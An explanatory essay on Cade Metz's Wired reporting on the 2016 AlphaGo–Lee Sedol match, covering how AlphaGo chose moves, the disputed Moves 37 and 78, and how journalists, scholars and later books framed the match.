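# Cade Metz's Wired reporting on AlphaGo and the 2016 Lee Sedol match

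## What happened in Seoul, and what did Metz write about it?

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. Cade Metz covered the match there for the American technology magazine Wired. He wrote a good deal about two moves. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game (Move 37) surprised the commentators, and Lee's 78th in the fourth (Move 78) turned that game in his favor, the only one he won. Metz told the story again in *Genius Makers* (2021), his book about the researchers behind modern AI.

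### Why Go was hard for computers

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, 361 points in all. Stones don't move once placed, but a player captures enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Go's rules are simple, but the number of possible games is enormous. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides. The usual figures for Go are 250 legal moves each turn and 150 moves in a game. That makes roughly 35^80, or 10^123, possible chess games and 250^150, or 10^360, possible Go games. No computer can search all the possibilities in either game, so a program has to stop somewhere and judge the position it has reached. In chess, counting the pieces gives a decent first guess. In Go, every stone is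 worth the same on its own, and whether a group of stones is strong or doomed may depend on fighting that starts fifty moves later on the other side of the board. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in New Scientist that the principles of good Go were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess".

This is why IBM's success at chess did not carry over to Go. Its supercomputer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. It searched huge numbers of continuations and scored the resulting positions largely by rules that people had worked out. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), a philosophical paper, classes Deep Blue with the older, symbolic school of AI and AlphaGo with the rival school of neural networks, which learn from examples. Nobody managed to write good enough rules for Go. The best programs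 of the 1990s lost to beginners, and professionals could beat them even after giving them ten or more handicap stones (extra stones placed on the board before play begins).

Programs then improved a lot, though not enough to play a top professional on even terms. Zen and Crazy Stone beat professionals of nine dan, the highest rank, but only with four or five handicap stones. Rémi Coulom, the French programmer who wrote Crazy Stone, told Wired in 2014 that a win without a handicap was perhaps ten years off. In early 2016, many experts still thought a program as strong as AlphaGo was at least five years away, and some said ten.

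### From London to Seoul

DeepMind's aims went beyond Go. Its founders set out to "solve intelligence", as Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. The company first tested AlphaGo against a professional in private in October 2015, when Fan Hui, the European champion and a two-dan professional, came to its London headquarters and lost all five formal games. No program had ever beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. The 5–0 score slightly overstates AlphaGo's advantage, because Fan also won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published its paper on the program.

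Few people expected Lee to lose. Lee judged from the Fan games that AlphaGo played at the top amateur level, and he predicted that he would win by a landslide. Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian AI researcher, compared the program to a child prodigy without experience and also expected Lee to win. Hajin Lee, the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances. All of them were judging by games from October, and AlphaGo had become much stronger since.

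Lee was 33, held the rank of nine dan and had won 18 international titles. Journalists often called him the world champion, as in the headline of Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), or the top-ranked player, though neither description is quite right. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, notes that Go has no official world ranking and places Lee among the best four players of the time. Ke Jie of China was the unofficial number one. Google's description of Lee as "the best Go player of the past decade" is easier to defend.

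In early February the American Go E-Journal (2016), the newsletter of the American Go Association, announced that Lee and AlphaGo would play five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March for a prize of $1 million. Each player had two hours per game. After that, a player had to make each move within a minute and could overrun only twice without losing. White received 7.5 points to make up for moving second. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and strong amateur player, sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones.

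| Game | Date (2016) | Black | White | Winner | Moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | Lee | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 280 |

Every game ended in a resignation, so there are no final margins. AlphaGo had won the match by 12 March, but the two sides played all five games. The rules called for a random draw to decide the colours in Game 5, but Lee asked for Black because he had just won with White and thought a win with Black would be worth more. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, agreed. AlphaGo made what Hassabis called a "bad mistake" early in that game, recovered, and won the longest game of the five. Google gave the prize money to UNICEF, Go organisations, and science and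 technology education. Lee received $150,000 for playing and $20,000 for his win.

Professionals could explain to reporters in Seoul what a move did on the board, but the reporters, including Metz, depended on DeepMind for anything about what AlphaGo had calculated. In *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, Tanguy Chouard (2016), a Nature editor who had also watched AlphaGo beat Fan, describes sitting with Hassabis and David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers, during Game 1. About three hours in, Hassabis passed his phone around to other Google executives, and Chouard could tell from their smiles that they expected to win. DeepMind's engineers could read AlphaGo's running estimate of the position, but the public could not. Towards the end, Michael Redmond, the American nine-dan professional commentating in English, was still calling the game "very close", and hundreds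 of journalists were following it from two overflow rooms.

### Metz and his articles

Metz graduated from Duke University with an English degree in 1994. He also took courses in mathematics and programming, and worked as an intern programmer at IBM while he was a student. Duke University's *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent* (2021) traces his career from about a decade at PC Magazine to the British technology site The Register, where he was US editor, and then to Wired, where he was a senior staff writer and began to focus on AI. In 2017 he moved to The New York Times as a technology correspondent in San Francisco. According to the newspaper's hiring announcement, which the trade site Talking Biz News reprinted, he had spent six years at Wired and was "now at work" on a non-fiction book about a small group of AI researchers. He was therefore working on the book, which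 became *Genius Makers*, within two years of the match.

He had been on the AlphaGo story since the day DeepMind made it public. These are the pieces that other writers cite or quote, in order:

| Date (2016) | Title in Wired | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 January | "In Major AI Breakthrough, Google System Secretly Beats Top Player ..." | The Fan Hui match |
| 9 March | "Google's AI Wins First Game in Historic Match With Go Champion" | Game 1 |
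| 10 March | "Google's AI Wins Pivotal Second Game in Match With Go Grandmaster" | Game 2 |
| 11 March | "The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go" | Move 37 and how people in Seoul reacted |
| 13 March | "Go Grandmaster Lee Sedol Grabs Consolation Win Against Google's AI" | Game 4 |
| 14 March | "Why the Final Game Between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Is Such a Big Deal ..." | Looking ahead to Game 5 |
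| By 18 March | "In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future" | Move 37 and Move 78 as a pair |
| May | "What the AI Behind AlphaGo Can Teach Us About Being Human" | A longer feature on the match and its meaning |

Metz may well have filed other articles, since none of these covers Game 3. This account of them relies on quotations and summaries published by other people.

Some of the pieces were ordinary match reports that also contained a useful explanation. In the report on Game 2, a member of the AlphaGo team explained why the program sometimes made moves that looked slack. AlphaGo aimed for the highest probability of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points, which looks like a mistake to a spectator who counts points.

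*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper on how to document AI systems, cites Metz's Wired report on Game 4 for the fact that AlphaGo resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at below 20 per cent. The paper places the resignation at move 178, but the game record runs to 180. Physics Today summarised the same report the day after the game, writing that AlphaGo had won the match in "dominating fashion" but that Lee's win showed the program had not completely outstripped human players.

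Metz wrote "The Sadness and Beauty" the day after Game 2, with the match still undecided, and built it around one move and the people watching it. The blogger rfmcdonald, who notes that Metz was reporting from Seoul, quotes the passage in which Fan Hui first finds Move 37 odd and then keeps repeating the word "beautiful". Metz reported that Fan's world ranking had risen from 633 to around 300 since his own loss to AlphaGo. The article spread quickly. Tsai (2016), in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go*, quoted it at length on a software blog on 14 March, having found it through two other sites.

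Citations elsewhere give an exact day for the first six pieces. The date of "In Two Moves" is less certain, but the American Go E-Journal (2016) listed it among its links on Game 5 on Friday 18 March, so it was out by then. The article's opening, which Guess quoted on the data-management site Dataversity, compares the two moves and calls Lee's "just as beautiful" as the program's. The last article on the list, a feature, came out in May, two months after the match. The Loop's *What the AI behind AlphaGo can teach us about being human* (2017) is a blog post from the following February that shares the feature's title but only quotes it.

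### How many others were writing about it

Many other outlets also covered the match. On the day of the first game, American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Match Draws Global News Coverage* (2016) linked to stories in ten outlets. It listed Wired first, followed by The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Telegraph, The Verge, The Guardian, Gadgets 360, CNBC, MailOnline and New Scientist. For Game 4, the American Go E-Journal (2016) added National Public Radio, The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and The New Yorker. Another round-up, American Go E-Journal's *Latest AlphaGo News Coverage* (2016), included a BBC interview and the statistics site FiveThirtyEight.

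The headlines also show that several outlets, not only Wired, presented the match as historic. On 9 March, after the first of five games, Wired wrote of a "historic match", The Verge of a "historic victory" and CNBC of a "milestone", while The Telegraph wrote that DeepMind's program "makes history". Three days later, in *Google's Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human*, Morris (2016) wrote in Fortune that the third win was "a decisive step forward for artificial intelligence". Because nearly everyone called the match important, any claim that Metz's reporting in particular shaped how people understood it needs more specific evidence than his saying so too.

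The lists are a limited measure of coverage because the editors of an American Go newsletter picked the entries, mostly from the English-language press. The association was also close to the event, since Chris Garlock, its vice-president for communications, presented the official English broadcast with Redmond. That broadcast peaked at about 100,000 viewers during Game 1. Metz reported in "The Sadness and Beauty" that about 60 million people in China had watched the same game.

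## How did Move 37 and Move 78 come about, and was the reporting right?

AlphaGo chose its moves by searching ahead from the position on the board, as Deep Blue had. Its use of deep neural networks to guide the search and judge the positions it reached was new. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui, so details such as the size of the networks may have changed before AlphaGo played Lee.

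### How AlphaGo chose a move

The policy network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained the first version to predict the human player's next move, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on the online server KGS. The network was right 57 per cent of the time on positions it had not seen, while the best result from any other group was 44.4 per cent.

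DeepMind then improved a copy of this network through self-play, against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. If the copy won, the training procedure made all the moves it had played slightly more likely, and if it lost, slightly less likely. Dean, who teaches AlphaGo in a course at Cornell, puts the number of games at more than a million. The self-play network beat the human-trained one more than 80 per cent of the time. Without searching, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which held an amateur rank of 2 dan and ran 100,000 simulations before each move.

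Dean writes that the human-trained network won only 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, but the *Nature* paper gives that figure for an earlier network from 2015, which also learned only from human moves. Self-play may therefore explain only part of the jump from 11 to 85 per cent.

The value network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from it. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the self-play network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. In all the self-play games,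 a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, whatever the margin.

Monte Carlo tree search puts the networks to work during a game. AlphaGo runs a great many simulations from the current position. In each one it steps through possible moves for both sides until it reaches the edge of what it has already explored. It scores the position there by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game, which a much cruder and faster policy plays out to the end. Every move on the path then has its running average updated with that score. At each step of a simulation, the search takes the move with the highest value of

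Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the move's average score so far, P is its probability according to the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When AlphaGo stops searching, it plays the move it has tried most often.

Early on, the bonus u matters most, so the search mostly tries moves that a strong human might play. But a move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it, and the scores gradually come to matter more. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 30 per cent and another 0.01 per cent. After 2,999 visits to the first move, both have the same bonus. If the first move has been scoring badly by then, the search will try the second, and if the second does well, the search will keep visiting it.

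DeepMind took P from the human-trained network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. AlphaGo as a whole played better that way. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because humans consider a more diverse set of promising moves. Self-play still affected every decision, because the value network had learned from self-play games.

### Move 37

In Game 2, Lee had just played a white stone at Q11 (column Q, row 11), on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo answered at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line closer to the centre. Go players call this a shoulder hit and normally use it against a stone on the third line. Against a fourth-line stone, it lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge, which players conventionally considered too much to give away.

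The commentator Michael Redmond called Move 37 "creative" and "unique". Fan Hui told Wired, "It's not a human move." Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply.

After the match, Google wrote that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Dean explains that the figure comes from the human-trained policy network. It is the P that the search started with. The figure is the network's estimate of how likely a strong player on KGS was to choose P10 in that position, not a count from 10,000 games. Such estimates are probably unreliable for very rare moves, because the training data contain so few of them.

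The figure also doesn't measure the move's quality. The 36 stones on the board left 325 empty points, so someone choosing at random would hit P10 about 30 times as often as the network predicted. Many other points probably had equally low probabilities, and most of them would have been terrible moves. P10 differed from those because it did well in the search. If the Seoul version followed the published rule, P10 had received more visits than any other move by the time AlphaGo played it.

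Lee said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was based on probability calculation, but that this move convinced him it was creative. The move did come from probability calculations, but they covered the chance of winning as well as the chance that a human would play there. One of AlphaGo's creators told Wired that the team made the data sets and the training algorithms, but that the program's moves in general were "out of our hands". Fan's remark is fair too, as long as it means that strong humans would almost never play P10. The program still relied on human games to determine where to search first.

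An Younggil, an eight-dan professional who reviewed the game for the website Go Game Guru, was less enthusiastic about the move. He called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" but thought Lee's answer was "exquisite". The moves he called "brilliant" were 151, 157 and 159. He thought control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame, but Lee said he had never felt ahead. Kierulf (2016) was more impressed. In *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, a post written the same day on the SmartGo blog, he argued that the shoulder hit made two odd earlier moves work, and he noted that AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory in that area.

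AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a short note from a Go-analysis service, checks Move 37 with KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. KataGo would have made one exchange of moves first and then played P10, the same point AlphaGo chose. This is good evidence that Move 37 was sound, but it doesn't show that the move decided the game. An's review suggests that a lot was still undecided.

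### Move 78

The program that made mistakes in Game 4 was the same one that had played Move 37. A user in the Go forum Life in 19x19's thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* cites one of the developers as saying that AlphaGo would not change during the match.

AlphaGo had Black again, and the first 11 moves repeated Game 2. Lee then took territory around the edges, let AlphaGo build up the top and centre, and invaded late. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that Lee had been trying this approach since Game 2 without success. By move 77, commentators had begun to think he was losing again. Lee then wedged a stone at L11, between black stones at K11 and M11. Gu Li, a Chinese nine-dan professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it at all.

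AlphaGo replied at K10. According to WGBH's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016), Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter that this reply was a mistake and that the value network had put AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70 per cent at the time. The estimate only "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo then played a string of very bad moves, up to about move 101. Lee was ahead by move 92, and An considered AlphaGo's move 105 the final losing one. AlphaGo played well at times after that but never recovered, and eventually resigned.

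Google gave Lee's Move 78 the same 1-in-10,000 chance as Move 37. Because the probability was so low, AlphaGo would have spent very little of its search on Lee playing L11 when it was choosing its earlier moves. That could explain why it allowed the position to arise. It can't explain AlphaGo's reply at K10, because by then Lee's stone was on the board and the search started from there.

Players argued about the reply in another thread on the same forum, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. Uberdude suggested that AlphaGo normally carried over analysis from previous turns, and that an unexpected move left it with much less to build on. yoyoma answered with a chart of thinking times, which showed that AlphaGo had taken its usual minute or so over the reply. Since AlphaGo's estimate didn't fall until eight moves later, yoyoma doubted that a bit more time would have helped.

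David Ormerod of Go Game Guru had a related explanation. He believed AlphaGo had run into a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which drops lines that look unimportant and may drop one that turns out to be crucial. Ormerod conjectured this before any analysis of moves 79 to 87 was available. The search in the *Nature* paper actually keeps every legal move in the tree, but a move with a tiny probability may get so few visits that the effect is nearly the same.

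Ormerod called the bad moves from 87 onwards typical of Monte Carlo programs. The likely reason is that the scoring treated a narrow loss the same as a heavy one. Once nearly every line seemed to lose, the scoring did not favour a solid move over a desperate one that worked only if Lee blundered.

At the press conference, Hassabis gave Lee more credit. The German broadcaster DW reported that he said Lee had "pressured" AlphaGo into some mistakes. Yoyoma saw the change in wording as good public relations. Lee's own explanation was that AlphaGo was weaker with Black and responded badly to an unexpected move.

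### Did Move 78 have a refutation?

Several professionals said Move 78 could be refuted, and they found the refutation quickly. Kim Myungwan, a nine-dan professional, was commentating live with Hajin Lee, known online as Haylee. According to an early reply in apetresc's (2016) thread on the wedge, the two of them couldn't make Lee Sedol's move work if Black answered correctly. Kim thought the correct answer was L10, directly below Lee Sedol's stone, which leaves that stone one move from capture.

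Redmond came to the same conclusion about the wedge. He went over the game that night with David Silver and other DeepMind researchers, and the American Go E-Journal reported the next day that he was now convinced Move 78 didn't work. The DeepMind team was still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake.

L10 was not obvious to everyone, and An said he had missed it while watching. Some live commentators thought Lee could have made the wedge work by playing G11 first, which would mean his idea was good but his timing was slightly off.

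An amateur experiment from early 2018 shows that programs could miss the key moves too. *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero for analysis* used an early, fairly small network of Leela Zero, an open-source program trained through self-play. The tester set up the position before Move 78 and let the program run 5 million simulations. It never considered Lee's move, L11, and it estimated Black's chance of winning at over 80 per cent. The tester then played Lee's moves against Leela Zero, which gave the same replies as AlphaGo until move 83. There it chose a different point, and it played both sides from then on. Black's play never collapsed as AlphaGo's had, and White didn't win.

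luigi (2018) noted in *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* that the program had also missed L10. One game between two copies of the same network can't settle who should have won, especially when that network missed both disputed moves. KataGo provides better evidence. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead for Black in the play after Move 78.

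This doesn't make Lee's move a poor choice. Solomon, an amateur 5-dan in the forum thread, first suspected a bluff and then took it back. He still thought L10 would have left Lee worse off, but he argued that L11 was Lee's best move anyway and also the one most likely to cause an error. Lee was behind and needed complications, and the refutation was hard enough for an eight-dan professional to overlook.

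Metz's verdict that Lee's Move 78 was as beautiful as AlphaGo's Move 37 fairly reflects how the moves struck people at the time. But Move 37 was stronger. KataGo would also play it, after one preparatory exchange, whereas Move 78 succeeded because AlphaGo gave the wrong answer.

### Winning by half a point

Metz was right to report that AlphaGo's slack-looking moves came from ignoring the margin of victory. This follows from the training that Silver and colleagues describe, which gave no extra reward for winning by more. A human who is ahead also tries to play safely, but counts points to judge how safe the lead is and dislikes giving any away. AlphaGo would give up points if that raised its estimated chance of winning even slightly. Its move 167 in Game 2 looked like a blunder to commentators because it seemed to give Lee a chance, but An suggested that such a move might be better understood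 as "a declaration of victory".

In *Challenge Match*, Fan used AlphaGo's own data to analyse a more dramatic case from Game 5. At move 58 AlphaGo, playing White, made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones. Fan wondered whether it had blundered as badly as in Game 4, but found that its estimate of its winning chances had barely changed. Fan wrote that the choice was foolish by the usual human standard of looking for the best move, but White was not behind on the board as a whole, and the dead stones later helped AlphaGo elsewhere. Its estimate passed 70 per cent by move 68 and reached 92 per cent by move 144.

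Fan's reading is plausible, and AlphaGo did win the game. But a steady estimate doesn't prove that a strange move was a good one. In Game 4, after all, the estimate was about 70 per cent when AlphaGo played K10.

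## How did Wired and Genius Makers present the match as a turning point?

Metz's claims about the match grew bolder over time. The titles of his reports on the first two games gave the results and used the adjectives "historic" and "pivotal". His essays were about what the games meant for machines and people, and the one from May made much stronger claims than the one he wrote the day after Move 37.

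### Beauty, sadness and two matching moves

In "The Sadness and Beauty", Metz presented Move 37 mainly as a surprise. He describes AlphaGo leaving a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play elsewhere, and calls the new stone "completely unexpected in that particular place at that particular time". This description is fair, since strong players rarely make a shoulder hit against a stone on the fourth line. Snell singled out the passage in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, and Tsai later quoted it.

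In the same passage, Lee returns to the table and then spends nearly 15 minutes on his reply. He had gone out to smoke before Move 37, as Minocher (2024) points out in *The technological drama of AI*, drawing on Sormani's close study of the scene. His absence was therefore not a reaction to the move, though a reader could easily take it for one, and other studies have got the order wrong.

Wired was slower to celebrate Lee's win than The New York Times or The Verge. Its Game 4 headline called it a "Consolation Win", while the Times had "'Priceless' Victory" and The Verge had Lee striking back, according to the links listed in American Go Association's *Lee Sedol defeats AlphaGo in masterful comeback* (2016). By 18 March, Metz was ranking Move 78 level with Move 37. The opening of his "In Two Moves", which Guess quoted, does so and predicts that human genius "will only grow in tandem with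 our creations". Move 78 is weak support for that prediction, since Lee had lost four games out of five and the move worked because AlphaGo answered it badly.

The May feature made the strongest claims about the match. In the part that The Loop quoted, Metz wrote that with Move 37 AlphaGo "proved it understands", or at least "appears to mimic understanding" so well that nobody could tell the difference. He told readers not to weep for Lee or for humanity, because the move was "the moment machines and humanity finally began to evolve together".

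In Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018), Gil Press objected to the claim about understanding. He compared it with the columnist Charles Krauthammer's 1997 description of one of Deep Blue's wins over Kasparov: "Brilliantly. Creatively. Humanly." But Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said the team had not tried to emulate human thought. Press thinks Krauthammer and Metz both mistook fast calculation for a mind, and he suggests that the famous moves may have resulted from software bugs.

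Press is right that a surprising move is poor evidence of understanding. But AlphaGo was not simply brute force, since its self-play network won most games against Pachi without searching. Move 37 is also very unlikely to have been a bug if KataGo would play it too.

The sadness in Metz's first essay got less attention than the beauty. The philosopher Carissa Véliz also wrote about sadness in Practical Ethics' *A Sad Victory*, after watching *AlphaGo*, Greg Kohs's documentary about the match. Almost everyone in the film looked sad or troubled to her. A member of DeepMind's team says he couldn't celebrate, and Hassabis admits to feeling "ambivalent". Véliz grants that this may just be sympathy for Lee, or nostalgia, but suggests it may also be a warning that new technology doesn't always make life better, a possibility that Metz's phrase "evolve together" leaves out.

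### How close was this to DeepMind's own story?

Metz's account overlaps a good deal with DeepMind's. Google published DeepMind's lessons from Seoul soon after the fifth and final game, and "In Two Moves" also came out within days of it. Google's post highlights the same two moves, mentions that commentators had found some of AlphaGo's play "beautiful", and calls the match "really a human achievement" in which Lee and the AlphaGo team pushed each other towards new ideas. The resemblance may only reflect what people in Seoul were talking about that week.

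Wired made stronger claims about AlphaGo's abilities than the company did. In its post, the company described the win as "one small, albeit significant, step" and DeepMind as "still a long way" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. The post doesn't credit AlphaGo with understanding anything.

Google was bolder about practical uses, and named climate change and disease diagnosis among the problems DeepMind hoped to help with. IBM had made similar promises about Deep Blue. According to Minocher, the company talked about developing drugs, identifying DNA and managing nuclear arsenals.

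Metz's access to DeepMind improved his reporting. Without it, he couldn't have explained why AlphaGo gave up points when it was ahead. But it also meant that some of his best material came from people connected to the program. Fan Hui, who kept repeating "beautiful", had helped DeepMind improve AlphaGo, according to Véliz. An Younggil's review of Game 2 was less enthusiastic. Nobody outside the company could check the 1-in-10,000 figures.

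Other writers saw a turning point without relying on one beautiful move. The neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote his Scientific American column, *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, with one game still to play. "An era is over and a new one is beginning", he wrote, although he saw no genuinely novel insights in AlphaGo's algorithms. He credited known techniques, superb engineering and above all self-play, which he thought might be the "beating heart of any intelligent system". He also noted that running AlphaGo on many more processors had improved it only slightly, which is another problem for Press's argument.

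Koch was more specific about what might go wrong than Metz was in his much-quoted passages. He expected large but unknown consequences for jobs, surveillance and inequality. He was cheerful about Go itself, because chess programs had helped train stronger human players and people still run marathons in a world with cars.

An essay in Slate, which its co-publisher, New America, reproduced as *Be Like Lee* (2016), found beauty only in Lee's play. It described AlphaGo as having "bludgeoned Lee with a calculating efficiency" for three games before Lee won the fourth through "a transcendent moment of genius". Metz also used the words "genius" and "transcendent", but he credited both AlphaGo and Lee with moments of genius.

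Some coverage expressed more worry. Le Roux (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, reported for the news agency AFP on the day of AlphaGo's third win that experts saw a need to keep AI under human control. Quartz's *It's not a human move* used Fan's "so beautiful" to introduce the hope that machines might find solutions people can't imagine, but also described the fear that such machines might reach their goals in unforeseen and catastrophic ways. The Scientific American blog post *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* called the win a milestone but a relatively narrow one, though it still predicted that machines would replace people in any well-defined task.

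### What scholars made of the coverage

*Deep new* (Bory, 2019) compares the stories that companies and journalists told about Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Bory drew on newspapers, specialist magazines, biographies, the live broadcasts and the main documentaries. He found that in 1997 IBM and the broadcasters presented the match as a struggle between humankind and an obscure, humanlike machine that depended on its hardware. He found that in 2016 DeepMind and the media presented the match as a cooperative encounter with software that was transparent and unlike a human. Bory argues that stories built on beauty and trust can affect how readily people accept AI in everyday life.

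Metz's essays fit much of Bory's description. "Evolve together" presents the defeat as cooperative, and Fan's "not a human move" presents the machine as unhumanlike. But Bory's contrast is too simple. Minocher points out that much of the coverage still pitted man against machine, that AlphaGo also needed a lot of hardware, and that DeepMind kept the program inaccessible to Go players. "Transparent" is partly right, because DeepMind did publish its methods in detail.

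Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening, so Wired's hopefulness may not have been typical of the American press.

Minocher argues more broadly that the news media relied on DeepMind's publications and so spread a story of superhuman ability. He thinks scholars then repeated the mistake by studying the company and the press while ignoring ordinary Go players. His material includes DeepMind's papers and blog posts, the American Go Association's newsletters, and more than 800 posts from Reddit's Go forum between 2016 and 2020. The players in it argued about what AlphaGo meant and helped build Leela Zero, an open alternative.

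The complaint applies only partly to Metz. He interviewed people in Seoul and wrote about how the games affected them, but most of those people were champions or DeepMind staff.

Critics risk overcorrecting, because showing that a company exaggerated doesn't settle what its program can do. Krašovec (2025) observes in *The AI effect today* that critical scholars of AI now seem to agree that deep learning is not intelligent at all, and uses their writing on AlphaGo as his example.

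### The match in *Genius Makers*

Metz's book *Genius Makers* came out in the United States on 16 March 2021, five years and a day after Game 5. It describes the match as the moment when the new AI movement "exploded into the public consciousness", in a sentence that The Christian Science Monitor's *Machines that learn* quotes. Metz had written in 2016 about what AlphaGo's play revealed, but this claim is about public awareness of AI.

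This newer claim is easier to defend, at least for East Asia. Game 1 drew 60 million viewers in China, Google counted 200 million page views for a hashtag about the match on the Chinese site Sina Weibo, and sales of Go boards jumped in Korea. The match also made the front page of The New York Times. The exact moment is debatable, though. Koch used nearly the same phrase in March 2016, but he thought AlphaGo had "burst into public consciousness" in January, with the *Nature* paper.

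In the book, the match belongs to a much longer story about neural networks. It starts in the 1950s with Frank Rosenblatt, whose machine learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right after seeing about 50 of them. Calum Chace, who reviewed the book, divides what follows into five phases:

- Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, turns the field against neural networks.
- Geoffrey Hinton keeps working on them for three decades.
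- Hinton and his students win an image-recognition contest in 2012. Google then buys his company for $44 million, and later DeepMind for $650 million.
- Fake news and biased algorithms bring disappointment.
- BERT, a language model, restores some confidence.

The Seoul match isn't one of these phases. Chace calls the 2012 contest the "AI Big Bang", so on this outline the technical breakthrough came four years before the public saw it in a Go match. This places the match more convincingly than Metz did in May 2016. The book also adds Google's business competition with Facebook and Microsoft at home and Baidu in China.

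Metz may also have become more cautious about machine understanding. The Kirkus review of *Genius Makers* credits him with the point that the name "artificial intelligence" may be a mistake, and adds that neural networks don't think but are superb at recognising patterns. If Metz shares that view of neural networks, he had moved a long way from "proved it understands".

Reviewers liked Metz's reporting. According to Chace, Metz did 400 interviews over eight years for Wired and The New York Times, plus 100 more for *Genius Makers*. Gilbey (2021) had interviewed at least four of the people in the book himself and recognised them in Metz's portraits. He expected future historians to treat Metz's interviews as "a seam of pure gold".

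Reviewers disagreed about how well Genius Makers handles the harms of AI. The Christian Science Monitor found that Metz is mostly less interested in ethics than in how researchers got to the present, although he does cover racist errors in photo recognition, Google's work for the Pentagon and the surveillance of Uighurs in China. Gilbey thought Metz "doesn't pull his punches" on these subjects. Both views can be true, since a history of researchers may report the harms frankly without spending many pages on them.

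Chace also objected that the book doesn't try very hard to explain how the technology works, and that Metz never gives his own view of how far AI has really advanced, even though researchers disagreed fiercely about it. Chace found that Metz likes and admires many of his subjects, which is part of the book's charm. That admiration may also partly explain why Metz doesn't give his own view.

A more recent Council on Foreign Relations book, Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026), centres on Hassabis and DeepMind. The book advertises "unprecedented access", and the council's announcement, *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, mentions more than thirty hours of conversation with him. Metz spread his story over about a dozen researchers, beginning and ending with Hinton, while Mallaby describes his subject as one remarkable man and his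 quest for machines that are "intuitive, creative, and even original".

That wording is close to what Metz wrote about Move 37 in 2016. The move has also kept its mystique among Mallaby's readers. *Book Review*, a post in a newsletter about AI books, calls it a "freakish play" that "defied all human logic". This is an exaggeration, because Go players were explaining the move's logic on the day of the game. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, found the still larger question of whether AI can become godlike running through the book. Mallaby's long interviews with Hassabis raise the same problem Metz had in Seoul, because the person who knows most about DeepMind's work also has the most to gain from a flattering account of it.

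### What writers on AI risk took from it

People who worried about advanced AI wanted to know whether AlphaGo was evidence of how soon, and how suddenly, AGI might arrive. They were less interested in the beauty of its play.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very capable AI, had already called the win over Fan Hui a sign that little time might be left. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *AlphaGo* replied that this argument "proves too much", because when programs first beat professionals at checkers or chess, people could equally have said that computers had found the foundation of intelligence and only engineering remained.

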